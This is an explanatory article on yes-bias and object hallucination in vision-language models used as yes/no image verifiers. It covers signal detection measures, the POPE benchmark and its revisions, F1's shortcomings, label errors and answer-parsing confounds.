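# Yes-bias and object hallucination in vision-language models used as yes/no verifiers of images

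## What does it mean to use a vision-language model as a yes/no verifier?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Given a photograph and the question "Is there a fork in the image?", it answers yes or no, and a program can act on that answer without anyone looking at the photograph. A VLM used this way is a binary verifier. The program uses its answer, or the probability it assigns to "yes", to decide whether an image meets a requirement. Often the requirement comes from an image generator's prompt, and the program uses the result to accept, rank or reward the generator's images.

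Suppose the prompt asks for a dinner table with a fork, and the generator returns a table laid with a plate, a knife and a folded napkin, but no fork. The verifier should answer no, and a yes would be a false approval. That error is a risk here because the picture is a suggestive image, meaning one that lacks the requested object but shows things that usually go with it.

Two faults could produce that yes. One is yes-bias, a tendency to answer yes regardless of what the image shows. The other is object hallucination, which means reporting an object that is not in the image. Here it would probably come from a co-occurrence prior, a tendency to report a fork because forks usually lie next to knives. The terms overlap a little, since any false yes reports an absent object in some sense. The important difference is whether the error comes from a preference for the word "yes" or from the other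 objects in the scene, and a single wrong answer cannot show which.

### How an image reaches the language model

Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, roughly one for each small patch. An adapter converts those vectors to the size and format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors together with the question and produces an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time.

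The adapter can be very simple. In LLaVA, the open model that *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, it was a single matrix that converted image features into a sequence of "visual tokens" by multiplication. Its successor LLaVA-1.5, which researchers often use to study these errors, has a small two-layer network instead. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) describes the 7-billion-parameter version, in which that network links a 24-layer encoder called CLIP to a 32-layer language model called Vicuna. The newer Qwen3-VL has the same overall design, but its adapter also combines each two-by-two block of image features into a single visual token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors then enter the language model's context like the embedding (the vector form) of any other token.

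According to *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023), training usually has three stages. Developers first train the encoder on images and the language model on text, separately. They then align the two using captioned images, and finally fine-tune all or part of the combined model on instructions and questions about images.

The model answers by predicting the next token from a sequence that mixes image vectors with words, and no component is dedicated to detecting forks. Its answer therefore depends on the pixels and also on what the language model has learned about dinner tables or how people usually answer questions.

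### Reading the verdict

The obvious way to get a verdict is to let the model generate text and then look for "yes" or "no" in it. The answer is usually easy to parse. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked text-only models for one-word answers and processed 152,788 yes/no responses, of which 99.4% contained only "yes" or "no". However, the word alone doesn't show how close the model came to giving the other answer.

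The alternative is to look one step earlier. Before it produces a token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Keep only the scores of the two answer words, l_yes and l_no, and convert them into a probability:

p(yes) = exp(l_yes) / (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no))

The probability of yes depends only on the difference between the two scores, l_yes − l_no. Scores of 12 for yes and 11 for no give a probability of 0.73, as do scores of 2 and 1, while a difference of three gives 0.95. This difference is the log-odds of yes, so yes and no are equally likely when it is zero, and yes is more likely when it is positive.

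Methods differ in which tokens they count. A vocabulary may hold "Yes", "yes" and "YES" as separate tokens, so *SAGE* (2026), a test of whether a model can match images to word senses, pools the spellings before normalising. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark of retinal images, also counts variants that begin with a space or a new line. Other methods use only the probability of "Yes". For example, *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) scores generated pictures by the probability of "Yes" among all possible tokens. If a model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.3, "No" 0.1 and everything else 0.6, that method would return 0.3, while the normalised formula would return 0.75.

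When the model always writes its highest-scoring token, and that token is one of the two answer words, it writes yes exactly when p(yes) exceeds one half, a threshold that nobody chose. An operator who has the probability can move the threshold, for example to 0.8 if false approvals are especially harmful. The written answer can also differ from the one the probability implies, for instance when the model's most likely opening is "The image shows", because the first-token scores of yes and no then describe words it was not about to write. *FOCUS* uses the parsed word as the label and the first-token probability for ranking and calibration.

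Although p(yes) is calculated as a probability, it is not a reliable estimate of the chance that the fork is there. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) calculated the probability of "unsafe" in the same way for seven VLMs, using 15 wordings of the same request. The standard deviation across wordings for the same input averaged 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and the benchmark. With a typical wording, the models' average confidence was 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points above their accuracy.

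### Error rates, sensitivity and criterion

Evaluating a verifier requires many images whose correct answers are known. Suppose we ask a verifier whether there is a fork in each of 200 images of dinner tables, 100 with a fork and 100 without. It answers yes for 90 of the images with a fork and 30 of those without. Its true positive rate (TPR), the share of images with the object that receive a yes, is 90%. Its false positive rate (FPR), the share of images without the object that receive a yes, is 30%. Its yes-rate, the share of all questions answered yes, is 120 out of 200, or 60%, while the correct share is 50%. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) treats the gap between the yes-rate and the correct share as its most direct measure of yes-bias.

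A stricter verifier might answer yes to 70 of the images with a fork and 10 of those without one. Both verifiers get 160 of 200 answers right, so they have the same accuracy, although they would behave very differently in use.

Signal detection theory, a framework for describing judges who must separate signal from noise, deals with this by splitting performance into two numbers. It supposes that every image produces some amount of evidence for the object, that the amounts follow two bell curves of equal width (one for images with the object, one for images without), and that the judge answers yes above some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. With z for the function that turns a proportion into its position on a standard bell curve:

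d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

criterion = −½ × [z(TPR) + z(FPR)]

A criterion of zero means no lean. A negative one means that the judge answers yes on little evidence.

| | TPR | FPR | Yes-rate | Accuracy | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient verifier | 90% | 30% | 60% | 80% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Strict verifier | 70% | 10% | 40% | 80% | 1.81 | +0.38 |

The two are equally good at telling tables with forks from tables without; they differ only in how much evidence they require before answering yes. Real models can have a much more extreme criterion. On Winoground, a test whose captions differ only in word order, Chan and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 7B answered yes to 95.4% of questions, although yes was right for only half of them, and had an accuracy of 53.4%. Those figures imply a TPR of about 99% and an FPR of about 92%. The resulting d′ of roughly 0.8 means the model could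 separate the cases a little, and the criterion of roughly −1.8 reflects a strong bias toward yes.

The share of a verifier's approvals that are correct also depends on a property of the images called the base rate, which is the share of candidate images that contain the object before any filtering. If a generator draws the fork in only 200 of 1,000 attempts, the base rate is 20%, and the lenient verifier approves 180 pictures with a fork and 240 without, so only 43% of its approvals are correct. For the strict verifier, the figure is 64%. The same two verifiers had figures of 75% and 88% in the balanced test, and the figures are lower here because the base rate is lower.

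### A simple model of the answer

It helps to have a rough picture of how the two faults combine. Write the log-odds of yes as a sum:

log-odds of yes = v + c + b

Here v is the visual evidence for the object itself, c is the co-occurrence prior, which the rest of the scene raises or lowers, and b is a fixed preference for yes. For the table without a fork, suppose v is −2 (nothing fork-shaped is visible), c is +1.5 (plate, knife, napkin) and b is +1. The sum is +0.5, so p(yes) is 0.62 and the verifier approves the picture. The answer would be no without b, when the sum is −0.5, or without c, when it is −1.

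The sum also suggests how to distinguish b from c. If we ask about a giraffe in the same picture, c turns sharply negative while b stays the same. We can also ask the reverse question, "Is the fork missing from the image?" Now v and c change sign, because evidence for a fork is evidence against its absence, but b still favours the word yes. The log-odds become 2 − 1.5 + 1 = 1.5, so the model answers yes again and contradicts itself. Comparing the two answers cancels b but not c. If every test image is a dinner table and every question concerns a fork, c hardly varies, so a measured criterion would combine it with b.

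It is reasonable to add a prior to evidence, as Bayes' rule does when written in log-odds. In ordinary photographs, a knife beside a plate is a decent reason to expect a fork. The prior becomes a problem when c and b are the wrong size for the images being checked, as they may be when the images come from a generator that often leaves out the fork.

This additive model is a simplification that real VLMs need not follow. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) measured the log-odds directly on images that contained the object in question. Blacking out the object lowered the log-odds but left them clearly positive, as a sizeable c would, although a remaining silhouette may have preserved some of v. With the whole image removed, the log-odds showed little preference either way. If the sum held strictly, b would then be close to zero, which is hard to reconcile with the 95%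 yes-rate on Winoground. More likely, the preference for yes depends on the kind of question, or on there being an image at all, so "fixed" is too strong a word for it. The shifts that Weng and colleagues found between wordings also suggest that it isn't fixed. The sum is still useful for distinguishing the two pulls, but its three terms need not correspond to separate mechanisms inside the model.

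### Origins in surveys and early datasets

Survey researchers identified the preference for yes long before VLMs existed, and they call it acquiescence. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, defines it as the tendency to endorse any assertion in a question, whatever its content. The classic test is the reversal described above. Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, while 42% disagreed with its opposite. Across seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, and 10% disagreed with both. Krosnick puts the average effect at about 10%. Some researchers attribute it to an agreeable personality and others to deference towards the interviewer. Krosnick favours a third explanation, in which people look first for reasons to agree and, if tired or unmotivated, stop there. A similar bias in a VLM does not necessarily have any of these causes, and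 Braun's text-only models leaned towards no when he questioned them in English.

For VLMs, the more relevant precursor is visual question answering, the task of answering free-form questions about images. Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015), in *Yin and Yang*, found that always answering yes got 68% of the yes/no questions in a leading dataset right. A network given only the question got more than 78% right. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that always answering yes scored 87% on questions that began "Do you see a", and that the answer to questions that began "Is there a clock" was yes 98% of the time.

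Yes was the more common answer because the people who wrote the questions could see the image, and people tend to ask about a clock tower when there is one. Occasionally, a type of question favored "no" instead. Zhang and colleagues found that answering "no" scored 98% on questions beginning "are there leaves on", apparently because people rarely ask about leaves on a tree that has them. A model that fits such data learns these regularities. If yes is right 68% of the time, the best guess before seeing anything has log-odds of about 0.75. This value acts as b, and it leads to errors when the model faces questions with a different balance of answers.

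Both teams responded by pairing images so that the same question had opposite answers. Zhang and colleagues worked with clip-art scenes and asked people to change each scene just enough to flip the answer. They counted a pair as correct only if the model got both scenes right, so a model that ignores the image must score zero. Their best model scored 10% after training on the original data and 35% after training on the balanced pairs. Goyal and colleagues used photographs, which people couldn't simply edit, so they had people pick a similar photograph with a different answer. The strongest existing system they tested, trained on the old questions, dropped from 60% accuracy to 54% on the new ones.

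## How does POPE measure object hallucination, and what do its scores hide?

To measure object hallucination, researchers need images whose objects are all listed, so that they can count anything else a model reports as an error. Many use COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators labelled every object from 80 classes, including people, cars and forks. In 2023, Li and colleagues turned those labels into a set of yes/no questions called POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which became a standard test of object hallucination. A binary verifier answers questions of the same form.

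### Counting invented objects in captions

Before POPE, the usual method was to let a model write a caption and look for invented objects in it. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, proposed a measure called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which has two versions:

CHAIR_i = invented objects / all objects mentioned

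CHAIR_s = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

For a photograph of a woman talking on a phone, one model wrote that she was sitting on a bench, but there was no bench. The bench was one of three objects in the caption, so CHAIR_i was 0.33 and CHAIR_s was 1. To find the objects, a program maps synonyms to the 80 COCO classes ("player" counts as a person) and does not count a hot dog as a dog. An object counts as present if either the COCO labels or the image's human-written captions include it.

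In another of their examples, similar to the dinner table without a fork, a model described a picture with no fork as "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork". A separate network that saw only the image predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. A language model that saw only the preceding words of the caption predicted "fork" first. The error therefore seems to come more from which words usually follow each other than from misreading the picture.

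CHAIR worked less well for VLMs because its score depends heavily on caption length. Li and colleagues asked five models for captions with two similar instructions, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". LLaVA's captions were about 40% longer with the second instruction, and the share containing an invented object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. For mPLUG-Owl, the share rose from 25.4% to 76.8%. The change of instruction even reversed the ranking of LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT on CHAIR_i. A longer caption has more chances to include a mistake, so a model that names one obvious object and stops will score very well. CHAIR also doesn't measure how a model would answer a question about an object it left out of its caption, which is what matters for a verifier.

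### How POPE works

Li and colleagues randomly chose 500 images from COCO's validation set, all with several labelled objects, and wrote six questions for each in the form "Is there a fork in the image?" Three of the questions name objects from the image's labels, so the correct answer is yes. The other three name objects that are missing from the labels, so the correct answer is no. The test comes in three versions, which differ in how they choose the absent objects:

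- In the random version, the absent objects are a random draw from the classes that the image lacks.
- In the popular version, they are the most common objects in the whole dataset that the image lacks.
- In the adversarial version, they are the missing objects that most often appear together with the objects in the image. A snowboarding scene might get a question about skis, and our dinner table one about a fork.

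Each version has 3,000 questions, half with the answer yes. All three versions use the same images and the same 1,500 yes-questions, so any large difference in a model's results between them must come from the absent objects. Li and colleagues also built question sets from two other image collections, A-OKVQA and GQA. *Mask What Matters* (2026) reports a total of 27,000 questions across all three collections.

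### The 2023 results

The first results were poor. Three of the five models answered yes to 95% to 100% of the questions in every version. InstructBLIP was the best of the five, but its accuracy fell from 88.73% in the random version to 74.37% in the adversarial one. The last column of the table below is derived in the next part and does not come from Li and colleagues' results.

| Model | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, adversarial | F1, adversarial | Yes-rate, adversarial | TPR, adversarial | FPR, adversarial |
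|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.03% | 50.00% | 66.67 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 53.30% | 50.67% | 66.82 | 98.67% | 99.33% | 98.0% |
| LLaVA | 54.43% | 50.77% | 66.98 | 99.10% | 99.87% | 98.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 77.83% | 66.60% | 71.37 | 66.67% | 83.27% | 50.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 88.73% | 74.37% | 78.45 | 68.97% | 93.33% | 44.6% |

These models are now of historical interest, but the way Li and colleagues scored them is still common.

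### Why F1 misleads

POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of yes answers that are correct) with recall (another name for the TPR). In terms of counts:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

A model that answers yes to every question in one version of POPE has 1,500 true positives, 1,500 false positives and no false negatives. Its F1 is 3,000 / 4,500, or 66.67 on a 100-point scale, even though it ignores the image. Answering by coin toss would score about 50, and always answering no would score zero. F1 leaves out correctly rejected images, which is a serious omission if the test is meant to measure how often a model approves images that lack the object.

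The number that a verifier's operator needs is the FPR. Li and colleagues did not report it, but we can recover it from what they did report. Half of the questions concern objects that are present and half concern objects that are absent, so:

yes-rate = ½ × TPR + ½ × FPR

FPR = 2 × yes-rate − TPR

In the adversarial version, InstructBLIP's false positive rate (FPR) is twice its yes-rate minus its recall, or 2 × 68.97 − 93.33, which is about 44.6%. The best model of 2023 said yes to nearly half of the images that lacked the requested object, which is hard to guess from its F1 of 78.45. Some papers, including *Mask What Matters*, list accuracy, precision, recall and F1 as their POPE metrics but not the yes-rate. Readers can still calculate the FPR on a balanced test as 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy.

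The same calculation shows that nearly all of InstructBLIP's decline in accuracy came from false approvals. Its TPR was about 93% or 94% in all three versions, as expected, since the yes-questions are identical. Its FPR rose from 16.5% with random objects to 31.2% with popular ones and 44.6% with adversarial ones.

InstructBLIP's yes-rate of 69% in the adversarial version could come from the co-occurrence prior as well as from yes-bias. By the formulas of signal detection theory, its d′ fell from about 2.5 in the random version to 1.6 in the adversarial one, and its criterion moved from −0.29 to −0.68, although the model and the wording of the question were the same. A likely explanation is that objects which suit the scene produce more evidence for a yes, so the curve for absent objects moved towards a cut-off that stayed where it was. This would change the criterion too, because it is measured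 from the midpoint between the curves for absent and present objects.

F1 hides similar differences between newer models. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) tested 17 open models. In the adversarial version with the original labels, InternVL2.5-26B and PaliGemma2-10B had nearly equal F1 scores, 85.9 and 85.5, but their FPRs were 24.1% and 5.1%. If these models had the same error rates when checking images from a generator that draws the requested object in 20% of its attempts, about 49% of InternVL2.5-26B's approvals would be correct, compared with 79% of PaliGemma2-10B's. PaliGemma2-10B would also reject more good images, since its TPR was 78.5%, compared with 93.5% for InternVL2.5-26B, but that may be acceptable to someone who can generate more images.

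### How stable are the scores?

Li and colleagues argued for POPE partly on the grounds that its scores hardly depend on the wording of the question. They tested LLaVA with four wordings, such as "Does the image contain a fork?" and "Can you see a fork in the image?" The F1 scores ranged from 66.67 to 68.65, with a standard deviation of 0.78. By comparison, CHAIR_i had a standard deviation of 3.22 across four caption instructions.

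This is weak evidence, because all those F1 scores are within two points of what a model gets by always answering yes. LLaVA answered yes to almost everything, so the wording had little chance to affect its answers. The test would have been more informative with InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-4, whose answers were more varied.

Li and colleagues checked whether InstructBLIP's and MiniGPT-4's yes/no answers agree with the captions they write. InstructBLIP answered no for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions, while MiniGPT-4 answered no for 1,445 and mentioned five. InstructBLIP answered yes for all 664 objects its captions mentioned, and MiniGPT-4 for 961 of 1,034. The answers are clearly related to the captions. However, InstructBLIP's captions were very short, so most objects would have been missing from them anyway, and a model can be wrong about an object in both its answer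 and its caption.

The method of reading the answer can matter a lot. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, recorded the first token of 9,000 answers from LLaVA-1.5 7B. It was always "Yes" or "No" with a leading space. A script that instead compares the scores of lower-case "yes" and "no" without the space is comparing two tokens that the model never writes. In the adversarial version, that script turned 924 of the model's 1,644 noes into yeses:

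| Tokens compared | F1 | Yes-rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" and "no", lower case, no space | 76.08 | 76.0% | 56.1% |
| All eight spellings | 82.21 | 45.2% | 12.1% |

The model gave the same answers in both rows, so the strong yes-bias in the first row comes entirely from the script. In the same study, a parser that looked in the wrong place gave InstructBLIP an F1 of exactly 66.67 in all three versions, while using the model's token scores gave 82 to 88. An F1 of exactly 66.67 is a reason to check the code before drawing conclusions about the model.

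It is not clear how many published results have this problem. Jayakumar and Thilak found six papers that gave a baseline F1 for LLaVA-1.5 7B on the adversarial version, ranging from 73.54 to 82.07. None stated how it read the answers, and differences in prompts or numerical precision could also explain the range. Five of the six reported improvements smaller than the 6.13-point gap between the two rows above. Such an improvement could still be real if the paper used the same method for both of its scores, but scores from different papers can't be safely compared.

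### Errors in the labels

POPE takes its reference answers from COCO's annotations, some of which are wrong. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) reported incorrect and ambiguous labels and introduced a revised version called POPE-R. Neuhaus and Hein later had two people relabel all 500 images by consensus, with "ambiguous" as a third option. They corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and called the result RePOPE.

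Most of the trouble was in the yes-questions. The object was absent in 9.3% of them, and another 13.8% were ambiguous. The no-questions were more reliable:

| No-questions | Object was present | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Popular | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Adversarial | 2.2% | 7.3% |

The wrong "no"s mostly involved objects that are easy to miss, such as a person behind glass or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases included a teddy bear, which may or may not count as a "bear".

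Many of the wrong yes labels came from images of things easily mistaken for the named object. Annotators had labelled parsley on a plate as broccoli, a scooter as a motorcycle, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. In those cases, POPE counted a false yes as correct and a correct no as a miss. After the relabelling, false positives in the random version nearly doubled for most models, rising from 60 to 111 for InternVL2.5-26B. The corrections had changed the labels of about 140 questions from yes to no, and the models seem to have often made the same mistakes as the annotators.

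The corrections changed the ranking by F1 considerably. These are some of the larger moves among the 17 models, with Ovis2-4B, the new leader, for comparison. The scores are averages over the three versions:

| Model | FPR on POPE | F1 rank on POPE | F1 rank on RePOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 14.4% | 1 | 10 |
| Ovis2-4B | 5.7% | 3 | 1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 13.6% | 4 | 12 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 4.3% | 12 | 2 |
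| PaliGemma2-3B | 2.7% | 14 | 4 |

The models that rose in the ranking were those that rarely said yes to absent objects. Under the original labels, their correct "no" answers to parsley and scooters had counted as missed objects. After Neuhaus and Hein fixed the labels, InternVL2.5-78B's TPR rose from 83.1% to 93.4%, and the more lenient InternVL2.5-26B's rose from 93.5% to 99.0%. The rankings by precision and by recall hardly changed, which is another reason to report the two error rates separately.

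### Saturation and the 80 classes

For many models, the random version is now too easy to be useful. On its 1,500 questions originally labelled "no", PaliGemma2-3B, InternVL2.5-78B and Ovis2-8B had only 10, 12 and 22 false positives. About 24 of those questions have a wrong or ambiguous label, so label problems are as common as the false positives the test is meant to count. Correcting the labels helps only a little, since many of the 17 models then score above 90% on both present and absent objects. The adversarial version still separates the models, with false positive rates from about 4% to 31% on RePOPE, but Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding tests with harder absent objects, such as DASH-B. POPE is still in use, and *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) took 9,000 of its 30,514 test questions from it.

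POPE also covers only the 80 COCO classes. The no-questions depend on this restriction, because an object can be presumed absent only if annotators looked for it in every image. POPE can therefore include a question about a fork but not one about a napkin, while people ask image generators for many objects outside these classes. The images are also ordinary photographs, so a low FPR on POPE may not carry over to generated pictures.

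To avoid needing human labels, Li and colleagues used SEEM, a program that outlines and names the objects in an image. On the same COCO images, InstructBLIP's adversarial accuracy dropped from 74.37% with human labels to 62.53% with SEEM's, where the figures imply an FPR of about 71%. They attribute the drop to SEEM's finer division of images into objects. Some of it could also come from objects that SEEM missed, because a correct yes about one of them would be counted as a false positive.

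### Later variants

To make the test harder, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, covered one object with a black patch in each of 500 COCO training images and asked whether the object was there. Their test, POPEv2, removes the direct evidence for an object but keeps the rest of the scene fixed, whereas POPE's yes- and no-questions are about different objects. LLaVA-1.5 7B wrongly approved 51% of the covered images, and most of the 11 models approved more than 30%. Larger models were not reliably better. Qwen2-VL's 2-billion-parameter version approved 5.8%, and its 72-billion-parameter version approved 35.8%. However, a black patch is unusual in a photograph, and its outline may still hint at what is underneath.

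*H-POPE* (Pham and Schott, 2024) adds questions about colour, material and shape. In its hardest setting, the wrong attribute belongs to something else in the same picture. For example, a question might ask whether a road sign is green when the green thing is a tree. Generated images often have attributes on the wrong object too, and a test of objects alone would miss this error. InstructBLIP's accuracy on attributes fell from 72.2% with random attributes to 64.1% in the hardest setting. The three models tested said yes to more than half of the questions about objects, but usually to fewer than half of those about attributes.

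*VOPE* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) returns to text that the model writes itself. An invented toy in a story about a picture is not necessarily a mistake, although CHAIR would count it as one. Long and colleagues therefore extract the objects from the story and ask the model whether each is really in the image. Hal-D is the share of the model's yeses that are wrong, and Hal-I is the share of its noes that are wrong. For stories by Qwen2.5-VL, Hal-D was 7.3% and Hal-I was 35.8%, so when the model denied that an object from its story was in the picture, it was wrong more than a third of the time. For GPT-4o, the figures were 10.8% and 26.5%. Both measures depend on what share of the objects in the stories are really present, so they are not the same as the error rates in POPE, where half of the objects are always present.

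## Do vision-language models always lean towards yes?

No, the direction of the bias depends on the model and the questions, and a single model can lean towards yes on some tests and no on others. Chan and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 7B, which answered yes to 95% of Winoground's questions, answered yes to only 42% of those in MME, a test with many questions about artworks, landmarks and films. Yes was the right answer to half the questions in each test.

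### Paired tests

The best evidence for a lean towards yes comes from paired tests, such as Zhang and colleagues' clip-art scenes. Each pair consists of two nearly identical items with opposite answers, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that always answers yes gets 50% of the individual items right but none of the pairs.

*NaturalBench* (2024) applies this design to everyday photographs. It pairs captioned photographs that older image-matching models had mixed up, so the two are usually alike. ChatGPT wrote questions with opposite answers for the two photographs, and people removed the faulty ones. Most of the questions call for yes or no, and the rest for A or B. A model gets credit for "question accuracy" only when it answers a question correctly for both images.

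With two possible answers, a model can get both images right, get both wrong, or give the same answer twice and be right once. Ordinary accuracy is therefore the share of questions with both right plus half the share with a repeated answer, which gives:

share of questions with a repeated answer = 2 × (accuracy − question accuracy)

The last column of this table applies the formula to the published scores:

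| | Accuracy | Question accuracy | Same answer for both images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 67.3% | 37.7% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 31.4% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 25.4% |
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 5.8% |

LLaVA-1.5 7B's accuracy of 67% shows some skill, but the model repeated its answer more often than random guessing would. Even o3 failed to change its answer on a quarter of the questions.

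The models often distinguished between the images anyway. *NaturalBench* also reports a score that sets the cut-off between the two answers separately for each question, so that the model must answer differently for the two images. This raised the question accuracy of LLaVA-1.5's 13-billion-parameter version from 38.6% to 86.2%, and GPT-4o's from 65.0% to 94.0%. The gain is partly an artefact, because guessing scores 50% under this rule instead of 25%. Still, LLaVA-1.5 usually gave an answer a higher probability for the image it was correct for, which its answers under the usual cut-off didn't show. A verifier that sees one image at a time can't set its cut-off this way.

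A low paired score shows that a model repeats its answer, but we need the yes-rate to know which answer it repeats. On the yes/no part of NaturalBench, Chan and colleagues measured a yes-rate of 85.7% and an accuracy of 60.2% for LLaVA-1.5 7B, which imply a TPR of 96% and an FPR of 75%. A repeated yes can also come from the co-occurrence prior rather than yes-bias. For example, if two images show similar dinner tables, the prior would push the model towards saying that both contain a fork.

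Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to separate such causes in *HallusionBench* by editing images. The test has 1,129 yes/no questions about 346 images, 181 of which people had altered. In one case they swapped Delaware and Arizona on a map, and GPT-4V still answered as if Delaware were the farthest north. When a model answers correctly about the original image but gives the same, now wrong, answer about the edited one, the paper attributes the error to the model's stored knowledge. LLaVA-1.5 13B scored slightly above chance on ordinary accuracy (46.9% against 46.0%) but below chance when it had to answer a question correctly for every version of the image (10.6% against 15.6%).

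Guan and colleagues also compared each model's yes-rate with the share of questions whose correct answer is yes. The yes-rate minus that share was +26 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 13B, +6 for GPT-4V, −2 for Gemini Pro Vision and −13 for InstructBLIP. Only about 42% of the correct answers are yes, so random guessing would give about +8, and GPT-4V said yes slightly less often than random guessing would. InstructBLIP's result is more surprising, because it had answered yes to 69% of POPE's adversarial questions.

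Chan and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5 7B show how much the questions matter:

| Test | Correct share of yes | Yes-rate |
|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 50.0% | 95.4% |
| HallusionBench | 42.2% | 89.8% |
| NaturalBench (yes/no part) | 50.0% | 85.7% |
| POPE, adversarial | 50.0% | 57.9% |
| POPE, random | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| MME | 50.0% | 42.3% |

They suggest that the model answers from its overall impression of the image, and says yes when that isn't enough to decide. An overall impression is often enough to identify a landmark, but not to tell which of two nearly identical captions is true. If they are right, a verifier is likely to do badly on suggestive images, where the overall impression fits the request and only a detail is missing.

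### Do text models lean towards no?

Part of a VLM's preference for yes or no could come from its language model, and text-only models differ in which answer they prefer. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models questions such as whether someone who is "probably" going to a party "might" be there. Most models had a fixed preference, strongly yes for some and strongly no for others. Because average accuracy can hide such a preference, Hasan and colleagues scored each model by the lower of its accuracies on yes-questions and no-questions. Only nine of the 29 beat chance. For a verifier, the equivalent score is the lower of its TPR and 100% minus its FPR, so a model that always says yes would get zero.

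Newer text models also seem less likely to agree when a user asks for agreement. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared neutral questions with versions such as "Luna is the better choice, right?" Across 45 models, the added "right?" changed the rate of agreement by between −32 and +32 percentage points. The effect went from +4 to −28 over successive GPT models and from +7 to −32 over successive Claude models. This comparison measures how models respond to a user who wants a yes, so it doesn't measure whether they lean towards yes when the question is neutral.

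Braun reported a lean towards no. He gave five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, nine tasks on legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. The neutral form of each question offered two options, such as "valid" or "void". Other forms asked whether the first option was right, whether the model agreed with it, or whether the model disagreed with it. In English, all five models chose the negative answer more often when the question was yes/no. GPT-4o picked the second option 37% of the time in the neutral form and said no 63% of the time in the yes/no form. It also said no to 43% of the "disagree" questions, where no means agreement. Braun concluded that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means, though his counts allow another reading. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

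The comparison for the "disagree" questions is a problem. GPT-4o chose the first option 63% of the time in the neutral form, so a consistent GPT-4o would have said no to 63% of the "disagree" questions, not 43%. The reversal test from survey research needs no neutral baseline. A consistent respondent says yes to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so half of its answers to the two forms are yes. In Braun's English data, the share of yes answers is 49% for GPT-4o and between 60% and 65% for the other four models, which looks more like acquiescence than its opposite. This is not firm evidence of acquiescence either, because a model that overlooked the "dis" in "disagree" could produce the same surplus of yes answers. The study shows that the form of a question changes the answers a great deal, but it is weak evidence for a general lean towards "no".

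### Two yes-rates for the same model

Papers disagree even about one model on one test. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, gave LLaVA-1.5 7B a yes-rate of 39.2% on POPE's random version with COCO images, whereas Chan and colleagues measured 49.67%. Two further measurements come from Jayakumar and Thilak, using all eight spellings of the answers, and from *CAST* (2026), a paper on reducing hallucination. The error rates below follow from the published accuracies or counts, and d′ and the criterion follow from the error rates:

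| | Yes-rate | TPR | FPR | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% | 2.7 | +0.66 |
| Jayakumar and Thilak | 41.1% | 79.4% | 2.9% | 2.7 | +0.54 |
| Chan and colleagues | 49.7% | 90.1% | 9.3% | 2.6 | +0.02 |
| *CAST* | 51.2% | 89.3% | 13.1% | 2.4 | −0.06 |

In the two papers with the disputed figures, the model was about equally good at telling present objects from absent ones. Its criterion for answering yes was looser in Chan and colleagues' run, which made its FPR more than four times as high.

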